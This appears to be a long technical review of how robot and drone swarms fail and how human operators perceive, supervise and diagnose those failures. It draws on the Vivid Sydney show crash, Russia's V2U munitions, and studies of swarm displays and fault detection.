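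These figures describe a worst case for one algorithm. The model assumes that every failure is a motor failure, and it extends the 90 per cent threshold from ten robots to a hundred. Completely dead robots hinder the swarm much less. It tolerated two of them in ten and took 387 seconds to leave one behind, and using those values in the same calculation raises the limit from about 35 robots to about 165. The general conclusion is more reliable than the numbers: if recovery time grows with the swarm while each robot's failure rate stays the same, then beyond some size the swarm cannot keep up with its failures.

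### The V2U's attack order

The Straits Times described queue-jumping among Russia's V2U drones when one loses sight of the drone ahead. This looks like a case of robots that each work properly but whose rules combine badly. The article does not give the mechanism, but a simple rule would be enough to cause the effect.

Suppose four drones have wings coloured red, orange, yellow and green, and each takes the target after the one attacked by the drone before it in that order. Smoke hides the orange drone from the yellow one, whose camera finds red instead, so yellow takes the second target. Green follows yellow and takes the third. Orange and yellow now dive on the same target, and no drone attacks the fourth.

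A cracked lens on the yellow drone could start the same sequence. That would be a component fault that spreads, and a new camera would fix it. When smoke is the cause, no part needs repair, so the designer would have to change the rule, for instance by giving each drone a fixed target that it keeps even when it loses sight of the others. But a drone with a fixed target cannot take over when its predecessor misses, and that ability is a main reason for having drones watch their predecessors.

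The only evidence for queue-jumping is one passage in one article, which describes no incident. There is more detail about what V2Us have attacked. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (John Hardie, Long War Journal, 2025) relays a report by the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov that seven of them struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, near a parcel depot and a market. Before diving, they formed a circle, using their wing colours to hold formation. Hardie points out that if the drones did choose civilian targets themselves, their software may have failed to tell civilian from military vehicles, or someone may have programmed them to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. Outsiders cannot tell which. Only the software failure would be a fault relative to the operator's intent, however wrong the deliberate programming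 would be by other standards.

It is also unclear whether anyone could correct a V2U in flight. Hardie writes that an operator can fly it manually over a mobile phone network. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that intercepted drones lacked the communication parts needed for operator control. The two accounts may describe different versions. If CSIS is right about current versions, faults can be corrected only in the next version of the software.

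### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing a light show over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival when the formation broke up. Eighty-nine came down, 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Nobody was hurt. The drones were probably not a swarm in the sense of robots that respond to their neighbours, although Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB (2026), described the event as a "drone swarm aerial display".

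The show's operator, Skymagic, plans its flights in advance. Skymagic's Ollie Howitt said in DroneDJ's *SKYMAGIC offers backstage view of its dazzling drone shows* (2022) that the company turns an animation into a separate path for each drone, and that drones in the air do not communicate with one another or have information about one another's positions. His account is four years older than the Sydney show and concerns the company's shows in general, but it fits DroneXL's description of such fleets, in which each drone checks its position against satellite signals and a ground link and moves back to its assigned point.

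*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, from SBS News, reports Skymagic's explanation that an unforeseen change in radio conditions made the drones' positions inaccurate. Some drones then made automatic failsafe landings, while others reached the virtual boundary around the show, shut down and fell. The company said the problem had not appeared in rehearsal or in checks just before take-off. DroneXL criticised this explanation, arguing that anyone surveying a busy harbour should expect a crowded radio spectrum. The ATSB has classed the accident partly as a datalink occurrence, but its investigation was still open, with a report due in the last quarter of 2026, so the account of the cause comes mainly from Skymagic.

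If that account is right, the 89 drones came down because each met the same disturbance, not because of what its neighbours did, so the failure was not emergent. Spectators on the shore could not have distinguished it from a flock breaking up because of bad rules. Skymagic needs a second way for the drones to determine their position and a better survey of the radio environment. Adjusting spacing or alignment rules would not help, because the drones do not use any.

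Drones in a planned show can also follow the wrong instructions correctly. In December 2024 a drone at a holiday show in Orlando seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. American investigators found that the crew had set the whole flight area 59 feet out of place, closer to the spectators, and had not updated the virtual boundary, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). These were two of several errors that night. The operator now requires independent checks of the show's settings and locks them before flight, which corrects the instructions rather than the drones.

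### Which faults swarms tolerate

Researchers have often described swarms as inherently fault tolerant because they have many interchangeable robots and no central part to break. In 2005, Winfield and Nembrini wrote that this tolerance comes with the design without extra effort, except in the case of partial failures. Winfield later set out with Bjerknes to challenge the assumption.

The claim that a swarm tolerates the failure of individual robots holds best when the failed robots stop working completely, and even then it depends on the task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish parallel work, which any robot could do alone, from team work, which needs several robots to interact. If forty drones each photograph their own field and one crashes, the team loses a fortieth of its output. In Bjerknes and Winfield's team-work example, a swarm of ten e-puck robots could not travel to a beacon with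 fewer than five working robots.

The argument that redundancy makes a swarm robust does not hold when a partly failed robot keeps influencing its neighbours, or when the robots share a cause of failure. Reliability formulas usually assume that robots fail independently. If ten robots each have a one in ten chance of failing, all ten fail together only once in ten billion missions. But if one radio disturbance can disable all ten, the chance of losing the team is the chance of that disturbance. Having no central controller removes one common point of failure, but the robots may still rely on the same satellite signal. They also run the same software, so a bad rule or a mistaken specification is present in every robot, including the spares.

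Much recent work still concerns the easier faults. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that a learned control policy kept swarms foraging, moving through a corridor and carrying out search and rescue after several robots had failed, without retraining. In those tests the failed robots simply stopped taking part, and the researchers do not offer the results as a worst-case guarantee. *Bugs with Features* (2025) studies fault tolerance in groups that move together by vision, a problem closer to the V2U's.

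Bjerknes and Winfield argued that large swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that detect failed neighbours and limit their influence. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) extends that idea to faults that come and go, such as a radio that cuts in and out, and reports no known earlier swarm method for them. Its robots organize themselves into a hierarchy and monitor one another. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes servicing robots as they wear out, before they hinder the group. This did as well as or better than waiting for faults to appear in almost all the cases tested. It would particularly suit worn motors, since a robot that goes in for repair while it can still move never holds the swarm in place.

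## Recognising and predicting what a team is doing

Before correcting the flock circling at the valley mouth, an operator has to recognise that it is circling, judge whether it will stop by itself, and predict what it would do if ordered to move on. These are all questions about the team's collective state, a short description of the whole group such as its centre, spread, heading, connectedness or type of movement.

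Human factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. The usual definition, by Endsley, has three levels, which *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) applies to swarms. Perception means noticing what is there, such as forty icons on a map. Comprehension means understanding it, for instance that the icons are circling. Projection means predicting what comes next, for instance that the drones will keep circling until their batteries run low.

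A team that shares out tasks by auction also has a collective state, which includes who holds each task and how easily that could change. Suppose aircraft 4 wins a site by bidding 12 litres of fuel against 13 from aircraft 2. If a detour then added two litres to aircraft 4's route, aircraft 2 would be the better choice and would win the site if it were auctioned again. A map with a line from aircraft 4 to the site shows an operator the current assignment but not how close the bids were.

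### Why the state is hard to see

Information about the robots often never reaches the operator. Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), gives the example of 200 robots that each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed. At 16 bits per value, one update of the whole swarm takes 12,800 bits. A link to the Moon could carry that, but several updates a second would be a heavy load, and a link to robots in the deep ocean would have far too little capacity. Distance also delays the information. A signal from Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive, and a display can only partly compensate by predicting where the robots are now.

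Even with a perfect communication link, a person cannot follow every robot. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking across a map. Each drone was red, blue, green or yellow, and one vanished partway through. The viewers then named its colour and rated their mental workload. Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same from one clip to the next, viewers were less accurate when it rose by at least eight and more accurate when it fell by at least eight. Smaller changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but workload ratings tended to stay high after a small drop. Hunt and colleagues read these patterns from plotted averages and report no significance tests. They also point out that software could often flag a real lost drone, so the task measures how many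 moving objects a person can keep track of.

A map of the robots' positions and headings does not show the rules they follow. Suppose two flocks have the same positions and headings, but the drones in one respond to neighbours within 50 metres and those in the other only within 10. One flock may stay together while the other breaks up, and an operator could not tell from the maps which was which. Knowing the rules is not enough to predict what a team will do either, since Couzin's simulated animals either circled or travelled under the same settings, depending on what they had been doing before.

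People also have little practice with swarms. Walker notes that swarms are rare in daily life, so researchers know little about how operators see them or learn to predict them. The dissertation reviews one experiment in which people did learn. Participants chose whether a swarm should gather or disperse to cover as much as possible of a map with obstacles. Over 50 trials, they improved from 60 per cent correct, a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, to 80 per cent.

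### Recognizing a behaviour in a crowd

To find out how well people recognize group behaviour, Walker recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person watched 24 twenty-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In 18 videos, some of the robots followed one of three behaviours while the rest moved at random. The behaviours were rendezvous (gathering at a point), flocking, and dispersion (spreading out). In the other six, every robot moved at random.

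In the first video of each behaviour, half the robots followed the rules and half moved at random. After each correct answer, the share following the rules was halved in the next video of that behaviour, to 25 per cent, then 12.5. After a wrong answer, it rose. A viewer's score was the highest share of randomly moving robots at which they still named the behaviour correctly.

The average score was 85 per cent, which leaves only about 300 robots following the rules. Lucky guesses probably raised the average a little. Rendezvous was easier to recognize than flocking or dispersion, as Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) first reported in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*. People who watched for longer did clearly better only with flocking. A flock needs time to agree on a heading, so there is little to see at first, whereas robots that gather or spread out do so from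 the start. Many participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear.

Participants were good at finding a pattern in noise, but an operator also has to notice when a pattern is missing or incomplete. Participants did worst on the videos in which every robot moved at random, so they sometimes saw a behaviour that was not there. If 300 robots out of 2,048 are enough to look like a flock, an operator might not notice that most of the robots aren't in it. The study did not test whether people can judge how many robots are taking part.

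### Four ways to show a swarm

Walker then compared four displays for a swarm of 256 robots. The full display showed every robot's position and heading. The ellipse display replaced the robots with an outer ellipse around the whole swarm, an inner ellipse around its middle half, and a cross at the centre. The other two displays showed only a sample of the robots. The border sample showed the robots, at most eight, whose positions define the smallest ellipse around the swarm. The scattered sample showed robots spread through the swarm so that nearly every other robot was in direct contact with one of them.

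In the prediction study, 26 people watched the swarm gather, flock or disperse for 30 seconds. As they watched, they used a touch screen to draw the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and they could revise it. The score was the area that the drawn and actual outlines shared, divided by the area that at least one of them covered.

| Display | Numbers sent per update for 256 robots | Average prediction score |
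|---|---|---|
| Full | 768 | 50.5% |
| Ellipse | 34 | 51.2% |
| Scattered sample | 2 to 256, depending on the robots' contacts | 46.9% |
| Border sample | 16 at most | 45.5% |

The ellipse display did as well as the full one with less than a twentieth of the data, and both did better than the samples. In an earlier experiment with 40 robots, which the dissertation reviews, operators who saw only the swarm's centre and an ellipse found as many targets as those who saw every robot, while operators who saw one robot's position per second did much worse.

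The scores also differed between behaviours, at 66 per cent for dispersion, 43 for rendezvous and 40 for flocking, but these differences are hard to interpret because the same drawing error lowers the score more when the swarm covers a smaller area. If someone gets the centre right but draws the outline one metre too wide all round, the score is (20/21)², or 91 per cent, for a swarm that ends up as a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and (3/4)², or 56 per cent, if the radius is 3 metres. Walker suggests that dispersion scored well because a dispersed swarm covers a large area.

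Comparing displays within one behaviour avoids this problem. For dispersion, the scattered sample was about as good as the full display, and the border sample was slightly worse. The results change if we count only predictions from the first 15 seconds, which are the most useful to an operator who may want to step in. The ellipse then did better than the scattered sample for rendezvous (37.5 per cent against 31.7), and the full display did better than both samples for dispersion (66 per cent against about 61). Early predictions for flocking averaged only 25 per cent. The robots started with random headings, so the swarm had no common direction to display in the first seconds.

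In the steering study, 21 people guided a flock of 256 robots past 20 randomly placed obstacles to a goal 80 metres away. They could drag a line on the screen to set a new heading, or switch the flock to a compact mode that was slower but less likely to break up. The simulation stopped three times in each trial, and participants drew the flock's outline and estimated its heading.

People who saw the border sample took longer to reach the goal, while the other three displays did not differ reliably. The full and ellipse displays gave the best estimates of position, and the full display gave the best estimates of heading. The scattered sample was poor for judging the swarm's outline but good enough for steering. Participants still ranked it the least helpful display, and Walker suggests that they may have felt less confident with it.

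Participants with better estimates of position and heading tended to reach the goal sooner, but the accuracy of those estimates explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in completion time. Someone steering a flock may need only a rough idea of its state, because they can correct mistakes along the way. An operator who gives one order and then turns to another team cannot make these corrections.

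### Trust and transparency

An operator's understanding of a team also affects how much they rely on it. Operators who trust a system too little may not use it when it would help, and those who trust it too much may not notice when it goes wrong. Many designers hope to get the balance right through transparency, which here means giving the operator information about the automation while it runs.

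In the trust study, 22 people searched for 100 hidden targets with a swarm of 32 robots. One robot needed 20 seconds to confirm a target and five robots together needed four, so keeping the swarm together was an advantage. Participants could set the flock's heading or order the robots to gather if they had drifted apart. One group saw the robots, the map and a count of targets found. The other also saw lines between robots that were in contact, and a graph of the swarm's area and its finds over the last minute. In two of the three five-minute trials, the software imitated faults by weakening, at five moments, the robots' tendency to align with one another.

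The extra information did not reliably lead to more finds, and trust ratings during the trials were about the same in both groups. In questionnaires after each trial, the group with more information reported less trust and a higher workload. Some participants said that the additions were unnecessary or distracted them from the swarm. Walker concludes that designers should draw such information on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that widens when the robots' headings diverge, but did not test this. The dissertation's last chapter also states that the additions made performance worse, but in its own results the group with more information explored slightly more ground and saw slightly more targets, although neither difference was statistically significant. Because the lines and the graph appeared together, the study can't show whether the lines alone would have helped.

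Lower trust is appropriate when a swarm is failing. Participants supervising the swarm trusted it less when its headings varied more, so they were reacting to visible disorder. However, the imitated faults made no reliable difference to their trust, and they gave no clear sign of noticing that the swarm was working badly. The faults may have been too mild to see, and 22 people is a small group.

The amount of information on a screen is a poor measure of transparency. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) and its follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), instead judge a display by its effect on the people using it. The follow-up considers how well operators of differing ability cope, how much they understand, how usable the display is, and how well people and robots perform together. In the first paper's experiment, operators supervised four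 groups of 200 simulated robots, and each group repeatedly had to pick the best of several options. One display showed every robot, and the other showed each group as a single abstract symbol. Performance was higher with the abstract display, and operators of differing ability did about equally well with it. The experiment did not settle which display gave operators a better understanding of the groups.

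### Reading the group as one thing

These results fit a more optimistic view, that people can understand what a group is doing well if the display treats the group as a unit. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues propose this as a general principle in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), arguing that the collective state is the basic thing a person perceives in a swarm. Many swarms have a few stable patterns, called attractors, that they return to after a small disturbance. The swarm in their model has two, a travelling flock and a circling torus, so an operator can think about two states instead of a hundred positions and headings.

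If this is right, people should be able to recognize the patterns, switch a swarm from one to the other and adjust each of them. Brown and colleagues offer evidence for each of these abilities, but concede that it cannot prove the principle, since people could have these abilities even if the principle were false. They also acknowledge that they never directly measured how people perceive a swarm. Their evidence that people can recognize the patterns is their own impression of some plotted paths and a simple computer program that classified the swarm correctly from a few robots.

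Their other principle is a trade-off between span, the number of robots a person observes or influences, and persistence, the time they spend doing it. In the plotted paths, a viewer could tell a torus from a flock by watching 20 per cent of the robots for two time steps, or 2 per cent of them for 20 time steps. In a swarm of 100, either method gives 40 sightings of individual robots.

For finer judgements, observing longer makes up less well for sampling fewer robots. To estimate a flock's heading to within 5 degrees, Brown and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds of reports from 20 robots or 7.2 seconds from two. Each robot reported ten times a second, so the estimate took 40 reports from the 20 robots but 144 from the two. The flock's heading drifts, so older reports become less useful, which limits how much observing longer can help.

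They then asked 33 people to look after four flocks of 100 robots and keep each within 5 degrees of a target heading that drifted at random. Only one flock was on the screen at a time. To predict how many flocks a person could manage, they used a formula from research on teams of independent robots:

number of flocks = NT / (IT + OT) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a flock stays close enough to its course without attention. OT is the time needed to observe its heading, and IT is the time needed to correct it. In the easiest condition, NT was about 19.25 seconds and OT and IT totalled 5.5 seconds, which gives an estimate of 4.5 flocks per operator. When few robots were visible and the operator could influence few of them, OT and IT totalled 18.5 seconds, and the estimate fell to about two flocks.

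| Robots visible and open to influence, per flock | Drift of target heading | Flocks predicted | Flocks managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 70 | Slow | 4 | 2.93 |
| 20 and 70 | Fast | 2 | 1.72 |
| 2 and 40 | Slow | 2 | 1.48 |
| 2 and 40 | Fast | 1 | 0.51 |

The formula correctly predicted which conditions would be harder, but it overestimated how well people would do in all of them. In the two middle conditions, people managed about the same number of flocks, but they reported more effort when they could see and influence fewer robots.

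Pilot tests for this experiment had shown that people took too long to judge a flock's direction by eye, so the software calculated the average heading of the visible robots and drew it as a line, with dashed lines for the uncertainty. The results therefore show that people can manage flocks with the help of a good summary, but they provide little evidence about whether people perceive a collective state unaided.

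Walker's results support the case for summaries. The ellipse worked as well as the full display, and many participants looked for the whole pattern instead of following single robots. Longer viewing made up for noise in the flocking videos, as expected from persistence. But Walker also found limits that the two principles do not cover. Which robots the operator sees matters as well as how many. The scattered sample was better for steering than the border sample, which contains almost no information about how the robots inside are spread out. People could also recognize a flock long before they could predict where it would end up.

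Ecological interface design, a method that engineers first developed for industrial plants, has a similar aim. Its displays show how the limits on a system affect its goal, so the operator doesn't have to work out the connection. Fuchs, Borst and colleagues, in *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms* (2014), applied it to four simulated drones surveying a Dutch town. Their map shaded the area that the drones' cameras would cover. It also coloured each stop on a drone's route white if the drone could reach it and return, yellow if the drone could reach it but not return, and red if the battery would run out before the drone got there. An unreachable stop also left a hole in the shading.

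Ten people used the display in five scenarios, some with weak batteries or strong wind. Most runs succeeded. The designers had meant one scenario to be impossible, but six participants solved it by changing which drone flew which part of the pattern. A common complaint was that all the drones' routes used the same colours, so people could see that something was wrong but not which drone had the problem.

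Fuchs and colleagues conclude that operators understood the system better with the new display, but nobody in the study used the old one for comparison. The drones flew prepared routes and did not react to one another, so the study is closer to the team that photographs sites than to the flock, though it leaves out that team's bidding.

### Measuring what operators know

Most studies of swarm displays measure how well the task went and assume that operators who did well understood the situation. Wattearachchi and colleagues measured understanding separately. In their simulation, 20 robots searched for a target by moving towards places where they or their neighbours had picked up a stronger signal. The operator received messages about hazards that the robots could not sense, and tapped squares on a tablet map to make the robots avoid those areas. The operator could also swipe to push nearby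 robots. The map showed active robots in dark blue, disabled ones in light blue and trapped ones in yellow, according to their companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025).

Each of the 31 participants, mostly students, did six five-minute tasks. Twice in each task, the software hid the screen and presented 14 questions, such as where the robots were or how many would soon be disabled. Afterwards they rated their own awareness. The measure of success was the distance between the centre of the surviving robots and the target at the end.

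In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly brought the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between correct answers and distance). Correct answers about perception and projection had correlations of about −0.6 with distance, and those about comprehension only −0.32. Knowledge and success were much more closely linked than in Walker's steering study, perhaps because the tablet operators knew about hazards that the robots did not. However, Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second round partly because the correlations there were more significant, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Attentive people may also do better at both the questions and the task.

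People's ratings of their own awareness had no significant correlation with distance from the target, so they were a poor guide to performance. The paper is inconsistent about how these ratings relate to correct answers. It reports a correlation of −0.51, which would mean that people with more correct answers felt less aware, but the text describes the two as rising together.

Practice had mixed effects. With hazards scattered over the map, the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 metres in the first round to 2.5 metres in the second. With hazards that moved from square to square, it rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5 metres, and with spreading hazards it did not change reliably. The paper calls the display learnable, but performance improved for only one of the three hazard types.

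### What a display must show for an operator to notice a fault

An operator who sees only an average can miss a fault. If twenty of the forty valley drones turn 40 degrees left and the other twenty turn 40 degrees right, the average heading is still straight ahead, although no drone is flying that way. The display also has to show the spread of headings, as Brown's dashed lines do.

A measure of spread does not help when every robot makes the same mistake. A drone with its steering jammed 26 degrees off course eventually pulls the whole flock onto its heading. The flock is then compact and perfectly aligned, so an ellipse or a measure of agreement would make it look healthy. The operator can notice the error only if the display shows the ordered course next to the actual one. Brown's display also did this, with a line for the target heading and dotted lines for the permitted error.

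An operator needs a different cue to spot a single straggler. Suppose 39 drones are spread along 20 metres and one lags 100 metres behind the rearmost of them. The straggler moves the flock's average position by less than 3 metres, which is easy to miss. The cross in Walker's ellipse display marks the midpoint between the outermost robots, so it would move back by 50 metres, to a spot where there are no drones. An operator who took the cross for the flock's location would be badly misled. But the inner ellipse would stay with the main group, and the gap between it and the cross would be a clear sign that a drone had fallen behind.

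Missing things are harder to notice than added ones. Fuchs and colleagues expected people to spot problems from holes in the shaded area, but participants mostly reacted to the red lines. Operators would probably also have trouble noticing a drone that vanishes from a crowded map, or a site that no aircraft has bid for. A display should add a symbol to mark each of these. It should do the same for a robot that has stopped reporting, instead of showing its last position as if it were current.

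Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce operators' workload by leaving out detail, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. A summary that lets operators look closer would serve both needs, provided it also identifies which robot an alert refers to, which the Delft display did poorly.

Operators can notice a fault without knowing its cause. In the scenario that Fuchs's team had thought impossible, only one of the ten participants noticed that the wind was unusually strong. Those who solved it rearranged the routes until the warning colours were gone, which was enough for that task. But an operator who steers a flock back on course without finding the jammed drone will have to correct its course again.

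## Finding the cause of faulty group behaviour

An operator who notices that a flock is off course has detected a fault but not diagnosed it. Detection only requires comparing what the team is doing with what it should be doing. Diagnosis means finding the cause, and repair means removing the cause or limiting its effects. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (O’Keeffe, 2025) uses the same three stages for swarms that maintain themselves. In these swarms, detection can be a yes or no, while diagnosis has to identify the faulty robot and the sensor or motor that has failed. An operator has to consider more possible causes, including the rules, the mission file and the weather.

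Diagnosis and repair overlap in practice. According to *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, a swarm working without people has to carry out a repair to learn whether its diagnosis was right. Some repairs need no diagnosis. In a team that assigns tasks by auction, a robot that stops responding makes no bids, so its work goes to other robots whether its radio or its battery has failed.

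### The five-robot example in reverse

In the line of five robots that average their headings, an end robot that starts 26 degrees off course leaves the whole line 4 degrees off. An operator has the opposite problem: they see the line flying 4 degrees off and want to know why. The line settles on 4 degrees whenever the starting headings satisfy

2h₁ + 3h₂ + 3h₃ + 3h₄ + 2h₅ = 13 × 4 = 52

If a line of five robots ends up 4 degrees off course, that error gives one equation with five unknown starting headings, so infinitely many combinations could explain it. One end robot may have started 26 degrees off, or both end robots 13 degrees off, or the middle robot alone 17.3 degrees off, or all five 4 degrees off. The cause may also have nothing to do with starting headings. A robot whose steering has jammed at 4 degrees would eventually turn the others to its heading. A crosswind or a compass error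 shared by all five could put the line off course even though every compass reads 0.

| Cause of the 4-degree drift | Compass readings once the line has settled | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| One end robot started 26° off | 4° | The headings disagreed at the start, and the line holds 0° if the operator orders it again |
| All five started 4° off | 4° | Every compass read 4° from the start |
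| One robot's steering is jammed at 4° | 4° | The line drifts back to 4° after the operator orders 0° again |
| Crosswind | 0° | The drift changes sides when the line turns round |
| Same compass error in all five | 0° | The drift stays on the same side when the line turns round |

The last two causes, crosswind and compass error, are the easiest to confuse. At an airspeed of 15 metres per second, a crosswind of about 1 metre per second would produce the drift if the drones steer by compass and don't correct for wind. Satellite positions would show a track 4 degrees off in both cases. But a wind from the west pushes drones to their right when they fly north and to their left when they fly south, while a compass error shifts them to the same side in both directions.

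### How the evidence disappears

Operators have only a short time to make some of these observations. At ten rounds per second, all five robots are within 1 degree of their final heading after 1.2 seconds, and within about 0.2 degrees after two seconds. A display that refreshes every two seconds would show all five almost perfectly agreed on the wrong heading, and the robot that started the error would look like the other four.

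A robot that appears faulty may be working properly, because causes act through chains of neighbours. Suppose three aircraft bid for two sites, one at a time, and each aircraft can take only one. Aircraft 1 would use ten litres of fuel for site A, aircraft 2 eight and aircraft 3 fourteen. For site B, they would use five, nine and twelve litres respectively. If the bids are accurate, aircraft 2 takes A and aircraft 1 takes B, using 13 litres in total.

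Now suppose a software error makes aircraft 1 halve its estimates. It wins site A with a bid of five, which leaves site B to aircraft 2, and the team burns 19 litres. The operator sees aircraft 2 heading for a site that aircraft 1 could have reached with almost half the fuel, and may well suspect aircraft 2, even though its bids were accurate. Comparing aircraft 1's bid with the fuel it burns would reveal the error, but nobody can do that until aircraft 1 has made the trip.

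Intermittent faults leave even less evidence. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* gives the example of satellite positioning that occasionally degrades in cluttered surroundings. The small position errors spread through the robots' shared estimates and gradually undermine their coordination without setting off an alarm. By the time an engineer tests the receiver, it may be working normally.

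A team may also hide a fault by compensating for it. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, simulated a robot that could not avoid collisions because its front proximity sensors had stopped detecting anything. In a flock, its neighbours moved out of its way, so the flock carried on and the other robots often failed to flag the fault. They did flag it when the robot got stuck against a wall, out of range of the group. A person watching the flock would probably also have noticed the fault only once the robot was separated from its neighbours.

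No robot holds a full record of what happened, because each can log only its own readings and the messages it receives. The logs are small enough to store easily. A drone that logs its own heading and those of six neighbours ten times a second, at 16 bits each, produces about half a megabyte an hour. But an engineer has to collect the logs from every drone, including any that crashed, and put the entries in order. In the line of five, an error at one end takes 0.4 seconds to reach the other. If the two end robots' clocks differ by half a second, the merged log can show the far robot turning before the one that made it turn.

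Replaying the mission in a simulator may not reproduce the fault, because the gusts and dropped messages will be different. The flock's behaviour also depends on its history, so a replay with the right settings may produce the wrong pattern if the robots start from scattered positions. When a replay fails to show the fault, the engineer can't tell whether they suspected the wrong cause or the random conditions were different. They can run the simulation hundreds of times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often the fault appears. This shows whether the suspected cause makes the fault more likely, but it can't confirm what caused the fault in the original mission.

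### Robots that check on one another

Researchers have tried to have the robots find faults themselves, soon after they occur. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a method based on fireflies. Every robot flashes its lights at regular intervals, and neighbouring robots adjust their timing until they flash together. In the usual model of such synchrony, each unit counts up to a threshold, flashes and starts again, and moves its count ahead slightly whenever it sees a neighbour flash. Once the robots are flashing together, they treat any robot that doesn't flash as faulty.

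Christensen and colleagues tested a method in which robots flash in synchrony and treat a missing flash as a sign of failure. They report that, on real robots and in simulation, the robots detected failed members correctly and in good time. A swarm with simulated self-repair also survived relatively high failure rates. The robots have to synchronize before a missing flash can indicate a failure, and they synchronize faster when moving than when standing still, according to the survey *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*.

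*Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* gives two reasons why a faulty robot may stop flashing. The fault may have disabled its lights or computer, or the robot may have detected the fault and stopped flashing on purpose. A robot that has jammed wheels but hasn't detected the fault keeps flashing in time with the rest, so the method would miss the e-pucks with failed motors that held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

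To catch partial failures, Tarapore and colleagues had robots watch how their neighbours behave. They simulated 20 e-pucks in an arena three metres square. Over each ten-second window, a robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour within a metre:

- Does it usually have another robot within 15 centimetres?
- Does it usually have one between 15 and 30 centimetres away?
- Has it covered more than 15 per cent of the distance it could have covered at top speed?
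- Does it change heading as it moves?
- Does it turn when other robots are near?
- Does it turn when none are near?

The robots exchange their answers and settle differences by majority vote. Each robot then classifies the 64 possible sets of answers as normal or abnormal, using a model of how immune cells learn to tolerate the body's own tissue. Sets that many robots share count as normal, and rare sets count as abnormal. After nine seconds the robots vote on whether each neighbour is normal, and more than five votes decide the result for the swarm.

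Tarapore and colleagues gave one of the 20 robots one of seven faults while the others gathered, dispersed, flocked, moved to a landmark or foraged. In the first four behaviours, the swarm flagged the faulty robot about 89 per cent of the time for five of the faults, including all the motor failures. It flagged a robot with dead proximity sensors only 55 per cent of the time, and one whose sensor gave badly wrong distances and directions for its neighbours 32 per cent of the time. During foraging, the rate for this last fault fell to 1 per cent, mainly because robots don't use that sensor while exploring or returning to the nest, so the fault barely affected the robot's behaviour.

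The swarm classified fault-free robots as normal 97 to 99 per cent of the time. The main exceptions came in two flocking runs, when between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock. These robots were behaving differently from the others, so the swarm was right to flag them, but a diagnosis of "faulty" would have been wrong.

When Tarapore and colleagues set the robots' clocks out of step by about five seconds on average, the mean time to detect a fault rose from 51 to 127 seconds.

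### Gradual wear and changing faults

In most such tests, one robot breaks suddenly while the others stay in perfect condition. Real motors collect dust and wear out, and this happens to every robot in the team at the same time. O'Keeffe simulated this with wheeled robots that collected resources and returned them to a base. The condition of each robot's motors and sensor fell gradually from near 1 (perfect) towards 0 (useless). In early trials, servicing robots at about 0.75 gave the best results.

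In O'Keeffe's method, each robot stores five-second patterns of its own speed, turning rate and power use, and keeps a score x for each pattern p:

rate of change of x = m(p, own) × (1 + k₁ × m(p, library)) − k₂ × Σ m(p, neighbour) − k₃

Here m measures how closely the pattern matches a record, which is either the robot's own last 50 seconds, a library of patterns labelled as faulty in earlier runs, or a neighbour's last 50 seconds. If several library patterns match, only the closest counts. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the weight of each part. The score rises when the robot keeps repeating a pattern that its neighbours don't show, and it rises faster if the pattern resembles a known fault. When the score passes 1, the robot counts as faulty.

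The method usually detected worn motors late, at a median condition of 0.40 to 0.53 without a library and 0.54 to 0.60 with one. This was still early enough to be useful, since robots in the preliminary trials failed to return to base only at 0.3 or below. In the final foraging tests, swarms using the method collected 70 to 97 per cent of what they collected when robots went for service at the best possible moment.

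The method also diagnoses faults. A score that passes 1 belongs to either a motor pattern or a sensor pattern, so the robot can tell these two kinds of fault apart. To tell whether the left motor, the right motor or both are worn, the robot takes the label of the closest pattern in the library. This was right in 79 per cent of attempts, or 87 per cent excluding false alarms. However, both motors were worn in 75 per cent of all detections, so a robot that always answered "both" might have done almost as well. Many correct detections matched no pattern in the library, so the robot made no diagnosis.

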